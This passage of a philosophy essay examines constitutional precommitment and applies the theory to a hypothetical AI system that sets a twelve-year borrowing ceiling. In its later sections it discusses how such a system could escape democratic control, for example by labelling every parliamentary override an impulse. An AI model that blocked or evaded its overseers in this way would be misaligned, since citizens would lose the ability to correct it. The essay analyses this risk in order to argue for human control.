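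But they were small groups restraining themselves for a short time, and almost everyone affected was in the room. Even so, the restraints affected people outside the groups. French voters could not re-elect a delegate they admired, and Americans could not find out what was being done in their name. A national referendum with a twelve-year term binds far more people for much longer.

Roger Sherman's answer to Gerry is more useful to supporters of the ceiling. When Gerry proposed to keep the western states in a permanent minority, Sherman said that the delegates were providing for their children and grandchildren, who were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. If people can't tell which side of a rule they or their families will end up on, a rule that binds others binds them too. Where two parties regularly alternate in office, a voter who wants to constrain the other party for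 twelve years has to constrain her own as well. The argument is weaker if one party expects to spend most of those years in opposition, or if the accounting rules restrict one party's preferred spending more than the other's.

Supporters can also point out that borrowing binds successors too. The seven-year-old who had no say in the ceiling would have had no say in the debt either, and she will be repaying it for longer than twelve years. Elster holds that a founding generation should not enable itself to use up the nation's natural resources, and one could say something similar about the nation's credit. But he also concludes, from the same principle of fairness between generations, that framers should make amendment relatively easy. A ceiling consistent with both conclusions would limit how much current voters can borrow but let later voters change the limit without much trouble.

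### Whether a commitment has to be self-imposed

Rothwell thinks Elster retreated for the wrong reason. She argues that he and nearly everyone else in the debate accept what she calls the agent-dependent condition, that a real commitment is one you impose on yourself. Critics of precommitment say later generations never chose the constitution, and defenders try to show that they chose it indirectly, but neither side asks whether they needed to choose it.

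Rothwell thinks a commitment doesn't have to be self-imposed. People often can't control whether they are committed, and their values and choices matter more to how they deal with the commitments they have. A man whose father falls ill, for example, may be committed to looking after him without ever having promised to, and "I didn't choose this" would sound odd as a reason for having no commitment. Rothwell traces Elster's mistake to the purpose of his first book, which was to work out when it is rational for an individual to restrain himself. For that question, the restraint has to be the individual's own doing. Elster then took the conditions for rational self-restraint to be the conditions for any commitment, found that constitutions didn't meet them, and gave up the idea that constitutions are commitments.

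She is right that we don't usually treat a public commitment as void because the people who made it are dead. A treaty doesn't lapse when the last member of the parliament that ratified it dies, and a young voter would be wrong to say it had nothing to do with her. The ceiling could likewise bind the child who was seven when it passed.

But the comparison with Ulysses was also meant to show why nobody could complain about being committed. The drinker has no grievance against the friend who keeps his keys, because he handed them over himself. If a commitment can be yours without your having made it, the ceiling can't be defended this way and needs another defence, such as that it is fair or that it works. It would also matter less who imposed it. If foreign creditors dictated the same ceiling after a default, the country might be just as committed to it, but its citizens would not say that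 they had bound themselves.

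## Waldron's two objections and Kis's reply

Elster's later doubts were mostly about framers. Jeremy Waldron's objections apply even if the framers were calm and public-spirited and everybody obeys what they wrote. In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, Waldron (1998) argued that the comparison with Ulysses fails in two ways. Citizens who later want to lift a constitutional limit are not in Ulysses' condition at the mast, and the judges who enforce the limit are not in the position of his crew. According to Kis, most theorists thought by 2009 that Waldron had settled the matter.

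### A later majority is not a drunk one

When a drinker asks for his keys back, his friend can discount the request because he is drunk, and once sober he would agree with her. Waldron denies that a parliament that wants to depart from the constitution is usually in a comparable state. He rejects what he calls the "predatory view of human nature", on which majorities are always ready to crush somebody's rights. He assumes instead that citizens argue honestly about justice and the common good but still disagree. If a view had majority support when the framers wrote the constitution and has since lost it, opinion has changed, but that doesn't make the new majority's view a lapse from what the community really believes.

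Suppose 55 voters in 100 back the borrowing ceiling, and four years later 55 in 100 want to exceed it to build the railway. Only ten voters need to have changed their minds, perhaps because they have watched the bridges on the old line decay. The other ninety think what they thought before. Anyone who calls the new majority drunk has to say that 45 of its members were already drunk at the referendum, when the people as a whole was supposed to be sober.

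Waldron expects such disagreements to last because people have no shared method for resolving them. His 1999 book, *Law and Disagreement*, contrasts morality with science. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on the book, explains that scientists who dispute a result mostly agree on what would count as evidence, whereas each moral view has its own account of what would justify it. Waldron doubts that there are objective moral truths, but his argument doesn't depend on that doubt, because even if such truths exist, a judge can only act on his opinion of what they are.

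This can happen without anyone being stupid or selfish. In *Constitutions as Living Trees*, Waluchow (2005) summarises the ordinary causes of disagreement that the philosopher John Rawls listed, such as conflicting evidence, vague concepts and differences in background.

For Waldron this is also a matter of respect. He argues that we credit people with rights because we think they can reason about right and wrong, so it is odd to protect those rights by taking the hardest moral questions away from them. He calls taking part in such decisions the "right of rights", a phrase from the nineteenth-century writer William Cobbett.

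The objection has little force where people agree. Taxpayers of every party, for example, might want to lower the interest rate their country pays. Panic also differs from disagreement, but Waldron thinks delaying the final vote would deal with it while leaving the majority in charge.

Waldron accepts that "everything is up for grabs in a democracy", at least where people disagree in good faith. Consani objects that, on this view, only another majority could decide whether a disagreement was in good faith, so Waldron must call it democratic when a majority strips a minority of its rights.

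### The friend who holds the keys

A friend who keeps a drinker's car keys seems to be in much the same position as Ulysses' crew. The drinker has told her not to return them before morning, whatever he says, and if the evening goes as expected, she only has to keep refusing. But suppose that at midnight his child falls ill and needs to go to the hospital. He has drunk less than he planned to, he can't get a taxi, and his earlier instructions don't cover the situation.

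The friend can stick to the words of his instruction, or she can ask what he would have said at eight if he had thought of the child. Either way, her judgment now determines whether he drives. Even if he chose his friend well and she decides better than he would, he does not control the decision.

Waldron's objection from independent judgment rests on a contrast between judges and Ulysses' crew. As Kis puts it, the crew act as if they were Ulysses' "externalized organs", whereas judges have to work out what an abstract principle requires in a case that its drafters never considered. Exact instructions are rare in politics, but Consani adds that Waldron would not object to an outside judge who had them, since that judge would merely carry out the will of the people who gave them.

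It doesn't because people disagree. People who can't agree on what equality requires can still agree to put the word "equality" in a constitution, and judges then have to decide what it requires. An AI system told to avoid "needless harm to growth" would likewise be in the friend's position every year, not just on the night when something unexpected happens.

### What Kis keeps of Ulysses

Kis accepts that citizens disagree and that judges use their own judgment, but he rejects Waldron's inference. If it worked, it would also condemn parliaments. Members of parliament are a tiny fraction of the citizens, most citizens may disagree with them on a given law, and they don't take orders from the people who elected them. Rousseau concluded that a people living under laws made by representatives has put itself into servitude. Waldron, however, regards an elected legislature as a form of self-government,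 so he needs to explain why delegating to a parliament is acceptable, and that explanation might cover other delegates as well.

Kis reduces the story of Ulysses to an outline. Somebody needs to coordinate actions, either his own over time or those of many people. This is difficult, and without help mistaken decisions will often prevail over correct ones. He therefore gives power to a separate agent, which makes the correct decisions more likely to prevail. But that agent could rule him, so he needs a way to control it. Kis thinks this outline fits at least three cases.

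| | Ulysses | Citizens and parliament | Parliament and a constitutional court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The difficulty | The song will cloud his judgment | Citizens disagree, and most have little reason to study the issues | Politicians may follow voters' mistakes to win elections |
| The agent with power | The crew | Elected representatives | Judges |
| Why its decisions are likelier to be correct | It follows an order he gave with a clear head | Representatives are better informed and can hold an orderly debate | Judges don't need votes, and have to hear complaints in detail |
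| The means of control | Exact instructions beforehand | Removal at the next election | Overruling by constitutional amendment |

Waldron treats two entries in the Ulysses column as essential to precommitment, the exact instructions and a later self whose judgment is clouded, but Kis replaces both.

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses's clouded judgment explains both why he needs the rope and why his earlier order, rather than his pleading at the mast, counts as his own. Kis relies instead on a difference in epistemic reliability between procedures. A people can have reason to adopt the more reliable procedure even if its judgment will be as clear next year as it is today.

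Kis answers the objection about disagreement in the same way. Someone who loses a vote under a poor procedure, when a better one was available, can fairly suspect that the majority keeps the poor one because it suits them. If she loses under the best procedure available, she may still think the decision wrong, but she has much less reason to think the others rigged the vote against her. She can then regard the decision as that of her own community, which tried in good faith to treat her as an equal.

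Kis points out that exact instructions both bind the agent and do so before it acts. An agent under both constraints can't be free to use its judgment, so Kis keeps the binding force but applies it after the agent acts. The people cannot tell the agent what to decide, but they can reverse its decision or dismiss the agent.

### Trusting a procedure without trusting its results

People who dispute whether last year's laws were right will not easily agree on which procedure produces right laws most often. Kis answers that some evidence about a procedure does not depend on its results. He mentions the adversarial trial as one example. A court that lets both sides question the witnesses is more likely to reach a correct verdict than one that hears only the prosecutor, and we can see this without knowing who is guilty.

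He applies the idea to the choice between parliaments and referendums, where two old arguments favour referendums. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, a majority is even more likely to do so. With 10,001 voters who decide independently, each with a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Aristotle argued that a larger group brings more points of view to the debate.

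Kis replies that a larger electorate makes each voter less careful. Understanding a pension reform takes many evenings, and one vote among millions has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so most people sensibly don't make the effort. Random errors would mostly cancel out, but Kis thinks many errors run in the same direction. One of his examples, fiscal illusion, bears directly on borrowing. People don't notice all the taxes they pay, so they think public services are cheaper than they are and ask for too many. Condorcet's result then works in reverse. If each of the 10,001 voters has a 49 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

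Members of parliament, by contrast, deal with public affairs for a living. They can buy expert advice with taxpayers' money, and their votes have a realistic chance of affecting the outcome. They can debate with an agenda and deadlines, which millions of people can't. They also need votes from outside their usual following, which gives them a reason to find out what distant groups want.

None of this evidence depends on whether parliament was right about any particular law, but people may disagree about how much it proves. Waldron had argued in his book that people disagree even about who reasons best about rights. Some favor those with the most at stake, some favor ordinary people, and some favor scholars, while others think scholars' fine distinctions get in the way. If so, a people can't act together on the advice to give power to whoever is most likely to be right. For example, someone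 who trusts those who would suffer from a mistake won't be persuaded by the fact that members of parliament have research staff.

Kis's approach works best for errors of fact. A voter who thought hospitals cost half what they do can find out she was wrong, and she can see in advance that a body that checks the figures will make fewer such mistakes. The approach works less well for deciding how much this generation may leave for the next to pay, because two people with the same information can still disagree about that.

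### The machine that sometimes reverses the vote

A procedure could be accurate and treat everyone equally, and still leave people without control. Kis uses a thought experiment to answer the doubt that control matters when no single citizen controls anything in a large democracy. A woman votes for a proposal that passes by 1,000 votes, so it would have passed even if she had voted against it or stayed at home. If that means her intention doesn't matter, then nobody else's does either, and officials might as well feed the ballots into a machine that occasionally, at random, counts every yes as a no and every no as a yes. The machine would still give all ballots the same weight and favour no one.

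The voters would feel insulted, and Kis thinks they would be right, because they marked their ballots to support one side and the machine can ignore that. So equal treatment isn't enough for self-government. A voting system must also satisfy positive responsiveness, which means that a vote for an option must never make that option less likely to win.

Kis then points out that representative government violates this principle one step later, when the elected representatives decide. His example leaves the policy unnamed, but it can be applied to the railway. One party promises to build it only if a certain condition holds in the first year, and another promises to build it whatever happens. A supporter of the railway votes for the second party, which wins. Its members then study the plans and honestly conclude that it should not be built under any conditions. Officials counted her vote correctly,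 but it made the railway less likely.

Parliament differs from the machine because voters can remove the party at the next election. Its members know this, so they have reason to pay attention to protests, letters and the press in the meantime. Kis notes that removal is a loose form of control, since it repeals no laws and the new majority has to work out what the voters wanted. He still thinks it gives citizens enough control to rule their representatives in the final analysis.

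I think this is the best part of his reply, because it explains what the friend with the car keys lacks. The drinker can't dismiss her or reverse what she did at midnight. This part of the reply also makes the defence of parliament depend heavily on the timing of elections. The defence would largely fail if voters had to wait twelve years to remove the party that dropped the railway.

Elections also have a drawback, which is why Kis wants constitutional courts. A party may go along with voters' mistakes to win, sometimes for the respectable reason that its rivals would do more harm in office. Kis accepts this in ordinary policy unless the loss is very great, but not when the mistake violates somebody's rights. Judges don't have to please voters, and a person whose support no party needs can still bring a case.

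In return, parliament can overrule the judges by amending the constitution. Kis thinks this should be difficult but within reach of a broad and lasting coalition with sustained public support. An ordinary majority can also redraft a law that the court has struck down and pass it again, which forces the judges to reconsider. He says researchers still need to test, across many countries, whether courts make better decisions about rights.

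### Waluchow's more modest Ulysses

The Canadian philosopher Wil Waluchow defends the comparison with Ulysses by weakening the commitment. In *A Common Law Theory of Judicial Review* (2007), he concedes that Waldron is right if a charter of rights is meant to fix the moral limits of government in advance, because people who disagree about the limits can't commit themselves to them. But he thinks a charter can start from an admission of ignorance. The people who write it know that some future law will violate somebody's rights in a way that nobody intended, but not which law. They therefore promise to ask whether a law violates rights whenever a case arises, and appoint judges to do so.

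His model is the Canadian constitution, which courts have called "a living tree". Waluchow (2011), in *Democracy and the Living Tree Constitution*, traces the name to a case about the Senate. The founding statute of 1867 provided for the appointment of "qualified Persons", and in 1927 five women from Alberta went to court over whether this included women. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously ruled that it did not, but in 1929 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal, ruled that it did. Judges who followed the statute as everyone understood it in 1867, like sailors following orders, would have kept women out of the Senate.

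In his 2005 article, Waluchow joked that Waldron might think him an idiot for finding "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor". He argued that people can recognise the limits of their judgment without thinking of themselves as predators, and that it isn't degrading for them to ask others who are less hampered by those limits to review their decisions.

That is a fair answer to Waldron's complaint about respect, but it makes the problem of independent judgment worse, because a promise to ask the right questions leaves the answers to the judges. Stoljar, in *Waluchow on Moral Opinions and Moral Commitments*, reports Waluchow's view that judges can distinguish a community's authentic moral commitments from its mere opinions. This view brings back the idea that a society has a self with one part in charge, which Elster had rejected. If citizens disagree about what they are committed to, they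 will also disagree about whether the judges have identified those commitments correctly.

Waluchow's version is easier to accept because Canada limits how binding the judges' answers are. Section 33 of its Charter of Rights lets a legislature pass a law that it acknowledges conflicts with a Charter right or with a court's reading of one. The exemption lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Canadians can therefore set aside a ruling for a while without amending the constitution.

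### The borrowing ceiling under Kis's two conditions

Kis's two conditions are correctness and control. An AI system that judged borrowing better than citizens or their parliament would meet the first. Waldron argues in *Judges as moral reasoners* that even if judges made better moral decisions than legislators, the argument from democratic legitimacy would still count against giving judges the last word. He would presumably say the same of an AI system, and Kis agrees at least that being right isn't enough.

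Citizens would also need grounds for believing that the system judged better, and those grounds could not depend on whether they liked its ceilings. Kis's evidence about parliaments concerned information and incentives. An AI system could plausibly do well on information, since it could read everything the treasury publishes. Incentives provide weaker grounds. The system has no seat to lose, so it needn't humour voters who underestimate the cost of hospitals, but freedom from that pressure doesn't show that it judges well.

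Forecasts would be better evidence. Each year the system could publish the growth, tax revenue and interest payments it expected under its ceiling, next to forecasts by the treasury and by economists the opposition had picked. After a few years, even people who hated the ceilings could see whose forecasts had been closest. The country could run this trial for five years before giving the system any power.

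But a good forecasting record gives reason to trust the system with only part of the job. Suppose the system estimates that borrowing another 1 per cent of national income would put 100,000 people back to work and raise the chance of a debt crisis from 2 to 4 per cent. Even if both estimates are right, the country still has to decide whether the extra jobs are worth the extra risk. No later event will show everyone which choice was right, so no track record can show that the system is good at making it. Citizens could therefore have reason to trust the system's estimates but little reason to trust the borrowing ceilings it sets. This suggests a narrower delegation, in which parliament votes on how much risk to accept and the system calculates the corresponding ceiling.

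The condition about control is harder to meet. The referendum gave nobody the power to remove the system before its twelve years were up. Even if parliament could remove it, the threat of removal might work less well than it does with politicians, who behave differently because they want to keep their seats. A system indifferent to being replaced would not be deterred, although the company that supplied it might be. Parliament would also need another system or a committee ready to take over, or it would put up with a bad system.

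That leaves overruling, which takes two-thirds votes in two successive sessions. The fact that parliaments also find it hard to overrule constitutional courts doesn't justify this rule, because Kis's reasons for thinking that parliament seldom needs to overrule judges don't apply to the AI system. Judges have to wait for somebody to complain, can strike down a law only if it violates the constitution, and protect individuals from unfair treatment. The AI system would act every year without waiting for a complaint, and its ceiling would affect almost everything in the budget. It also wouldn't protect anyone's standing as an equal, since a country that mistakenly borrows 4 per cent of national income instead of 3 doesn't turn anybody into a second-class citizen.

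In these respects the system would be more like a legislature than a court, and Kis defends legislatures because voters can remove them every few years. By that standard the override is too difficult. A rule modelled on section 33 would come closer to meeting it. Parliament could set aside a ceiling by an ordinary vote if it said so openly, and the exemption would lapse after a year unless parliament renewed it.

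The economists would object that a government with such an easy way out will use it whenever it is tempted, and that lenders know this. The easiest override in the inflation example had the same weakness. Lenders would trust a ceiling more if ordinary majorities could not lift it, but Kis's argument requires that those majorities be able to do so within a few years, if not at once.

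## Impulse or change of mind, and how long a binding may last

In his essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer is easy in Homer. They ignore him while the island is near and obey him again once it is out of earshot, so they never have to examine his state of mind.

An electorate has no external sign to show when a temptation has passed. When a parliament wants to break the borrowing ceiling four years after the referendum, supporters of the ceiling may say that this is the temptation they foresaw, and the new majority may reply that it has changed its mind. Elster's original argument works only if the supporters are right. If the majority has changed its mind, the ceiling no longer protects it from an impulse, just as a friend who keeps your car keys after you have sobered up is no longer protecting you.

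### The nobleman who grew older

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

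Parfit compares this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. The friend can refuse when the smoker begs, because addiction clouds his judgment, and the same goes for Odysseus at the mast. But when nothing clouds a person's judgment, most of us think he can release others from their promises to him, whatever those promises say. Parfit's example is a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order not to. If he then tells them to forget that order and retreat, they should retreat.

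Ulysses and the general each give an order and later reverse it in much the same words, so the wording can't settle which order to obey. Ulysses' crew should follow his earlier order because the song has impaired his judgment. The general's judgment is unimpaired, and a scout may have brought him news in the night, after his first order.

The nobleman is not enchanted or drunk, but he may have grown greedy. Or suppose he has spent twenty years running farms, and has seen peasants on a neighbouring estate receive land without tools or credit and lose it to moneylenders. Then his later self is wiser, and his wife would be holding him to a young man's ignorance. Or he may just care about different things, without being wiser or worse. Parfit thinks she could still refuse him without believing his judgment has failed, if she regards the young man and the middle-aged one as successive selves.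 On this view, she made her promise to the young man, who no longer exists and so can't release her.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, pointed out that this reasoning also invalidates the original document. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the estates are his, and the young man had no right to sign them away. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may not be the self who promised. By the same logic, the young man she married has probably died, leaving her a widow and ending her marriage vows.

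Beck's objection implies that a person's earlier order should bind him later only if he is still the same self and is not thinking clearly. If he is the same self and is thinking clearly, he can cancel his own order, and if he is a different self, the earlier one had no authority over him.

In practice, the psychological connections between earlier and later selves come in degrees, and Parfit finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as those connections weaken. Beck adds that the older man keeps many of his memories and projects, so he keeps some right to release his wife, while she keeps some obligation to refuse. He says it is unclear whether this right and obligation cancel out.

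The idea of successive selves is more plausible for a country than for a nobleman, because many of the later voters are different people. Parfit thought that most people already regard a nation as nothing more than its citizens, living together on its territory and acting together in certain ways. But this makes Beck's objection harder to answer. Parfit noted that a person can promise to help you and all your later selves, but if he promises that his own later selves will help, you could object that he can commit only his present self. A country that adopts the ceiling can likewise promise moderation to its lenders and to later buyers of its bonds, but its power to promise on behalf of future voters who are now in primary school is more doubtful.

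### Three ways to recognise an impulse

To tell an impulse from a change of mind, one could look at how quickly the new preference passes, whether people later regret it, or whether it conflicts with a goal they have stated.

How quickly a desire fades is a good test of impulse in the case of the Sirens, whose effect wears off once the ship has passed, but a worse one in politics. According to the abstract of Pelc's lecture, on the University of Oxford's *Lester B. Pearson Inaugural Lecture* page, governments are as prone to temptation as people are. Its examples are printing money ahead of an election, imposing tariffs to please domestic lobbies, and stoking majority feeling against minorities. The urge to print money may well pass with the election, but a lobby can want its tariff for decades, and hostility to a minority can outlast everyone who first felt it. A test based on speed alone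 would count both as settled convictions. Some short-lived demands also deserve to win. After an earthquake, voters may be willing to borrow for rebuilding only while the ruins are on television, but they would be right to borrow.

Regret comes too late to guide a decision, so somebody has to predict it. Even a correct prediction that nobody will regret a choice would not show that the choice is right, because people tend to adapt to whatever was done to them. In 1979 Elster criticised the idea that parents may interfere with a child as long as the child will eventually see that they were right. As Rothwell quotes him, virtually any educational scheme could be "extended so as to produce its own justification". A strict enough upbringing can leave a child grateful for strictness. The same could happen with the ceiling. If parliament breaks it and builds the railway, towns will grow up along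 the line, and in thirty years hardly anyone living in them will regret the loan. If the ceiling holds, a generation will grow up with low public debt and politicians who praise thrift, and it may be just as pleased.

A conflict with a stated goal is more useful, because people can look for it at the time. A smoker who begs for a cigarette while saying he still wants to quit is contradicting himself. The ethics article *Binding the Self* (2023) argues more precisely that a person's earlier instruction has authority over her later one only insofar as it better expresses values she still holds when she gives the later one. By that standard, the crew may ignore Ulysses because he still wants to get home alive. The nobleman is no longer a socialist, so his wife should let him take back the gift of land unless it expresses something else he still values.

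A parliament, though, can contradict itself without a lapse by any member. Suppose its 300 members form three groups of 100 and vote on three questions.

| | Keep the goal of sustainable debt? | Does the railway loan fit that goal? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | No | No |
| Group B | No | No | Yes |
| Group C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Yes, 200 to 100 | No, 200 to 100 | Yes, 200 to 100 |

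Parliament has voted to keep its goal, has found that the loan conflicts with it, and has approved the loan anyway. Each member is still consistent, because Group A wants the goal and rejects the loan, Group B has given up the goal, and Group C thinks the country can have both. Philosophers call this kind of collective inconsistency a discursive dilemma. Someone who saw only the vote totals would think Parliament had acted on impulse, like the smoker with a cigarette in his hand, when its members had only disagreed. Jackson and Yariv's two citizens likewise looked impulsive together, although neither was.

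### Waiting, voting again and letting a rule lapse

Most constitution-makers use timing rules to avoid having to judge whether the people are acting on impulse or have changed their minds. They delay a demand, require more than one vote for it, or give a rule an expiry date.

A delay gives an impulse time to fade without anyone having to judge whether it is one. If people still want the same thing when the delay ends, they get it, so the later self decides. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, notes that some constitutions let parliament propose an amendment but leave its adoption to a newly elected parliament. This combines a delay with a second vote and lets voters replace the members in between.

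A repeat vote can block most impulsive overrides while letting most considered ones through. Suppose an override has a 20 per cent chance of winning a majority in any one session during a panic, and a 90 per cent chance after a settled change of opinion. If it has to win in two sessions, and the votes are independent, the chances fall to 4 per cent and 81 per cent. The second vote stops four-fifths of the overrides that would have passed in a panic, but only a tenth of those that would have passed after a settled change of opinion. If the panic is still going on at the second vote, the votes are not independent and the repeat may filter out nothing, so the gap between votes has to be longer than panics usually last.

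A supermajority rule, by contrast, can block a lasting change of mind as well as an impulse. If 180 of the 300 members want to lift the ceiling, and still want to ten years later, they will fail every time they try. Hohnerlein objects that such a rule lets a minority block changes to existing law, whereas under majority rule a minority can later become the majority and revise it.

The ceiling's override therefore filters out impulses by requiring a repeat vote, while its two-thirds threshold favours the earlier self over the later one even when the later one is calm. Two simple majorities with a general election between them would filter out impulses without favouring the earlier self. They would also make the ceiling easier to break, which matters to lenders.

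Delay isn't quite neutral either, because it benefits whoever prefers the status quo, and some decisions are worthless if they come a year late. But delay still leaves a way to change the law, unlike an outright ban on amendment. Even some constitutions that shield their basic principles from ordinary amendment, such as those of Spain and Austria, allow what Hohnerlein calls a "total revision" through a special procedure that involves the people.

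Voters who adopt a ceiling just after a debt crisis may be the ones acting on impulse, and Elster found that framers usually work after a crisis. An expiry date tests the original decision, because the rule is renewed only if people still want it once they have calmed down.

Twelve years is a long time to wait for that test. The country would adopt the ceiling in a single referendum, but parliament would have to vote twice to lift it early. If a second vote is a sensible precaution against borrowing in haste, it is equally sensible against adopting the ceiling in haste. The referendum could bind the country for two years at first, and for the remaining ten only if voters confirmed the ceiling after a general election.

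Some temptations come at predictable times. Where election dates are fixed, everyone knows when the temptation to print money will be strongest, so a law could forbid unscheduled borrowing in the six months before an election without anyone having to judge ministers' motives. The law would sometimes stop a government that had a good reason to borrow, but nobody could accuse the enforcers of inventing the danger.

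### If the AI system decides that the people is in a panic

Supporters of the ceiling might hope for a better test than the passage of time. The AI system could read every speech, poll and newspaper, and its designers might want it to distinguish a parliament that is panicking from one that has reconsidered. The law could then let the system disregard any override it classified as an impulse.

A system that blocks panicked overrides and allows considered ones would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 10 in every 100 votes to override come from panic, and the system classifies both kinds of vote correctly 90 per cent of the time. It would block 9 of the 10 panicked votes and 9 of the 90 considered ones, so half of the votes it blocked would be considered decisions.

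These mistakes would be hard to discover. A parliament that borrows too much can learn from the results, but when the system blocks a loan, nobody sees what the loan would have done. The system's defenders can always say that it spared the country harm, and engineers trying to improve it would have little to check its decisions against.

Even the figure of 90 per cent assumes that people could agree on which votes were impulsive. Doctors applying a self-binding directive can look for signs of mania that don't depend on whether the patient agrees with them, such as days with hardly any sleep. Nobody has a comparable list for parliaments. The system would have to rely on signs such as angry speeches, a hurried vote, or a conflict with the goal voters approved in the referendum. But anger may be justified, and a vote may be hurried because a bank is about to fail.

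An override's conflict with the goal is the worst evidence that it is an impulse, because the system itself works out each year what the goal requires. If parliament understood "needless harm to growth" differently, it would appear to be contradicting its own purpose. Parliament votes for an override only when it disagrees with the system's ceiling, so the system would always have a reason to classify the override as an impulse, and parliament could overrule the system only with the system's permission.

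Giving the system an advisory role would be less dangerous. Before the second vote, it could publish a comparison of the current debate with earlier ones that parliament came to regret, with supporting evidence, and members would then vote as they liked. Pelc has told the University of Oxford that knowing when to trust reason and when to trust the passions is a huge challenge, and members might welcome help with it.

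### Jefferson's nineteen years

When a binding lasts long enough, the people who want to undo it are no longer the people who made it. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter written from Paris on 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces but must not pass it on loaded with their debts.

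He began with an imaginary generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age together at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may borrow for 34 years, because they will live to repay the debt, but at 54 they may borrow for only one year. If they borrowed for longer, their successors would have to pay for what the dead had consumed.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looked for the point at which half of the adults alive on the day of a decision have died. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at those ages. Half of those over 21 at any given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no debt, law or constitution is valid for longer, and that enforcing one after that "is an act of force,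 and not of right".

One of Jefferson's examples is a loan from the bankers of Genoa to Louis XV's generation. The borrowers pay nothing for 19 years, after which the country pays 12⅝ per cent a year for ever. That is roughly what a loan at 5 per cent would cost if the unpaid interest were added to the debt for the first 19 years. The borrowers spend the money on eating and drinking, and Jefferson thought the people left to pay for it owed nothing.

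Jefferson wanted France's new constitution to bar both the legislature and the nation itself from contracting more debt than they could repay within 19 years. So the most famous opponent of binding later generations favoured a constitutional limit on borrowing. His limit protects later voters from debts run up by earlier ones. The AI-set ceiling does this too, but it also restricts how much the later voters themselves can borrow. His argument therefore supports the ceiling while the people who adopted it are still in the majority, and counts against it after that.

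People live longer now than in Buffon's table. If everyone could vote from 18 and died at 82, with equal numbers at every age, half of an electorate would be dead after 32 years. A twelve-year ceiling is well below both that figure and Jefferson's nineteen years. But Jefferson's figure depends on counting the deaths of all adults alive at the time of the decision, including those who voted against it. If 55 per cent of all adults had voted for the ceiling, its surviving supporters would make up less than half of the electorate in under six years. In the referendum imagined earlier, where 38.5 per cent of the electorate voted yes, supporters were never a majority.

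It also matters when people come of age. The child who was seven on referendum day gets the vote at 18, when the ceiling has a year left. Someone who was 17 has a much stronger complaint, because she will vote for eleven years under a rule she missed voting on by a few months.

Jefferson anticipated the reply that a new generation is free anyway because it can repeal old laws, but he thought repeal a poor substitute for expiry. He argued that the people can't assemble themselves, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way, so a law that lapses is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". For example, 101 members can preserve the ceiling during its twelve years just by refusing to vote against it, but once it has lapsed, its supporters have to win a vote to bring it back.

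Thomas Paine was as hostile as Jefferson to rule by the dead. In *Rights of Man* (1791) he attacked Edmund Burke for relying on a declaration in which Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, had submitted the English people and their posterity to the Crown for ever. Paine called the wish to govern beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". But he accepted old laws more readily than Jefferson did, because he thought the living consent to a law when they could repeal it and don't. This argument is reasonable for an ordinary statute, but much less convincing for a rule that may have survived only because a third of parliament likes it.

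### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison answered in February 1790 that the dead leave benefits as well as debts. One generation may drain fields or repel invasions, and later generations who benefit can fairly be asked to help pay. He suspected that the American debt of his own day was mainly for the benefit of posterity. Fairness, he argued, requires only that the living not inherit more in debts than the dead provided in benefits.

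This helps the railway's supporters. If the line will carry passengers for sixty years, it is odd to make taxpayers in the first nineteen years pay for all of it. A ceiling based only on how much the country owed, regardless of what it had bought with the money, would fail Madison's test.

His practical objections were about what would happen as the expiry date approached. If every law lapsed at once, property rights would lapse too, and people who wanted the old rights back would struggle violently with people who wanted new ones. Property would start to lose value years before then. A government that people kept revising would lose the respect that comes with age, and if they failed to agree on a new one in time, they would have no government. Rothwell makes a similar point by quoting an old joke that an Athenian who left home for three months wouldn't recognise the city on his return because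 of all the new laws.

Most of this doesn't apply to a single rule with an obvious fallback. When the ceiling lapses, parliament goes back to deciding on borrowing by ordinary vote. Lenders may well become nervous in the eleventh year, but the country will still have a government.

Madison's more philosophical objection is harder for Jefferson to answer. A majority can bind a minority only because everyone has accepted majority rule, and people born later never expressly accepted it. Unless silence counts as assent, each new adult would have to agree expressly to majority rule, or everyone would have to pass every law again unanimously. Jefferson needs tacit assent too, because under his scheme someone who comes of age in a law's second year must obey it for seventeen more years without having voted on it.

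Tacit assent may be enough to make an inherited law legitimate, but it is not the act Elster required for self-binding. In 1979 he described the general difficulty as a paradox of democracy, in which each generation wants to be free to bind its successors without being bound by its predecessors. A supporter of the ceiling can test whether this applies to her by imagining that her parents' generation had passed the same ceiling, with the same override, shortly before she could vote. If she would have wanted it gone, she is claiming a power that she would deny to them. Holmes's answer to Jefferson, that inherited procedures let each generation decide for itself, does not help her, because the ceiling takes a decision away from later generations.

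### A people that outlives its voters

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld rejects the assumption that self-government means government by the living. In *Freedom and Time* (2001), he argues that neither a person nor a people can be free by following its will at each moment. Someone who spends ten years becoming a surgeon, for example, has to keep training on many mornings when she would rather not. On Rubenfeld's view, a people governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over time, which can take generations. His argument doesn't require a later majority to be acting on impulse, because people can hold to a commitment even when their preferences have changed for sensible reasons.

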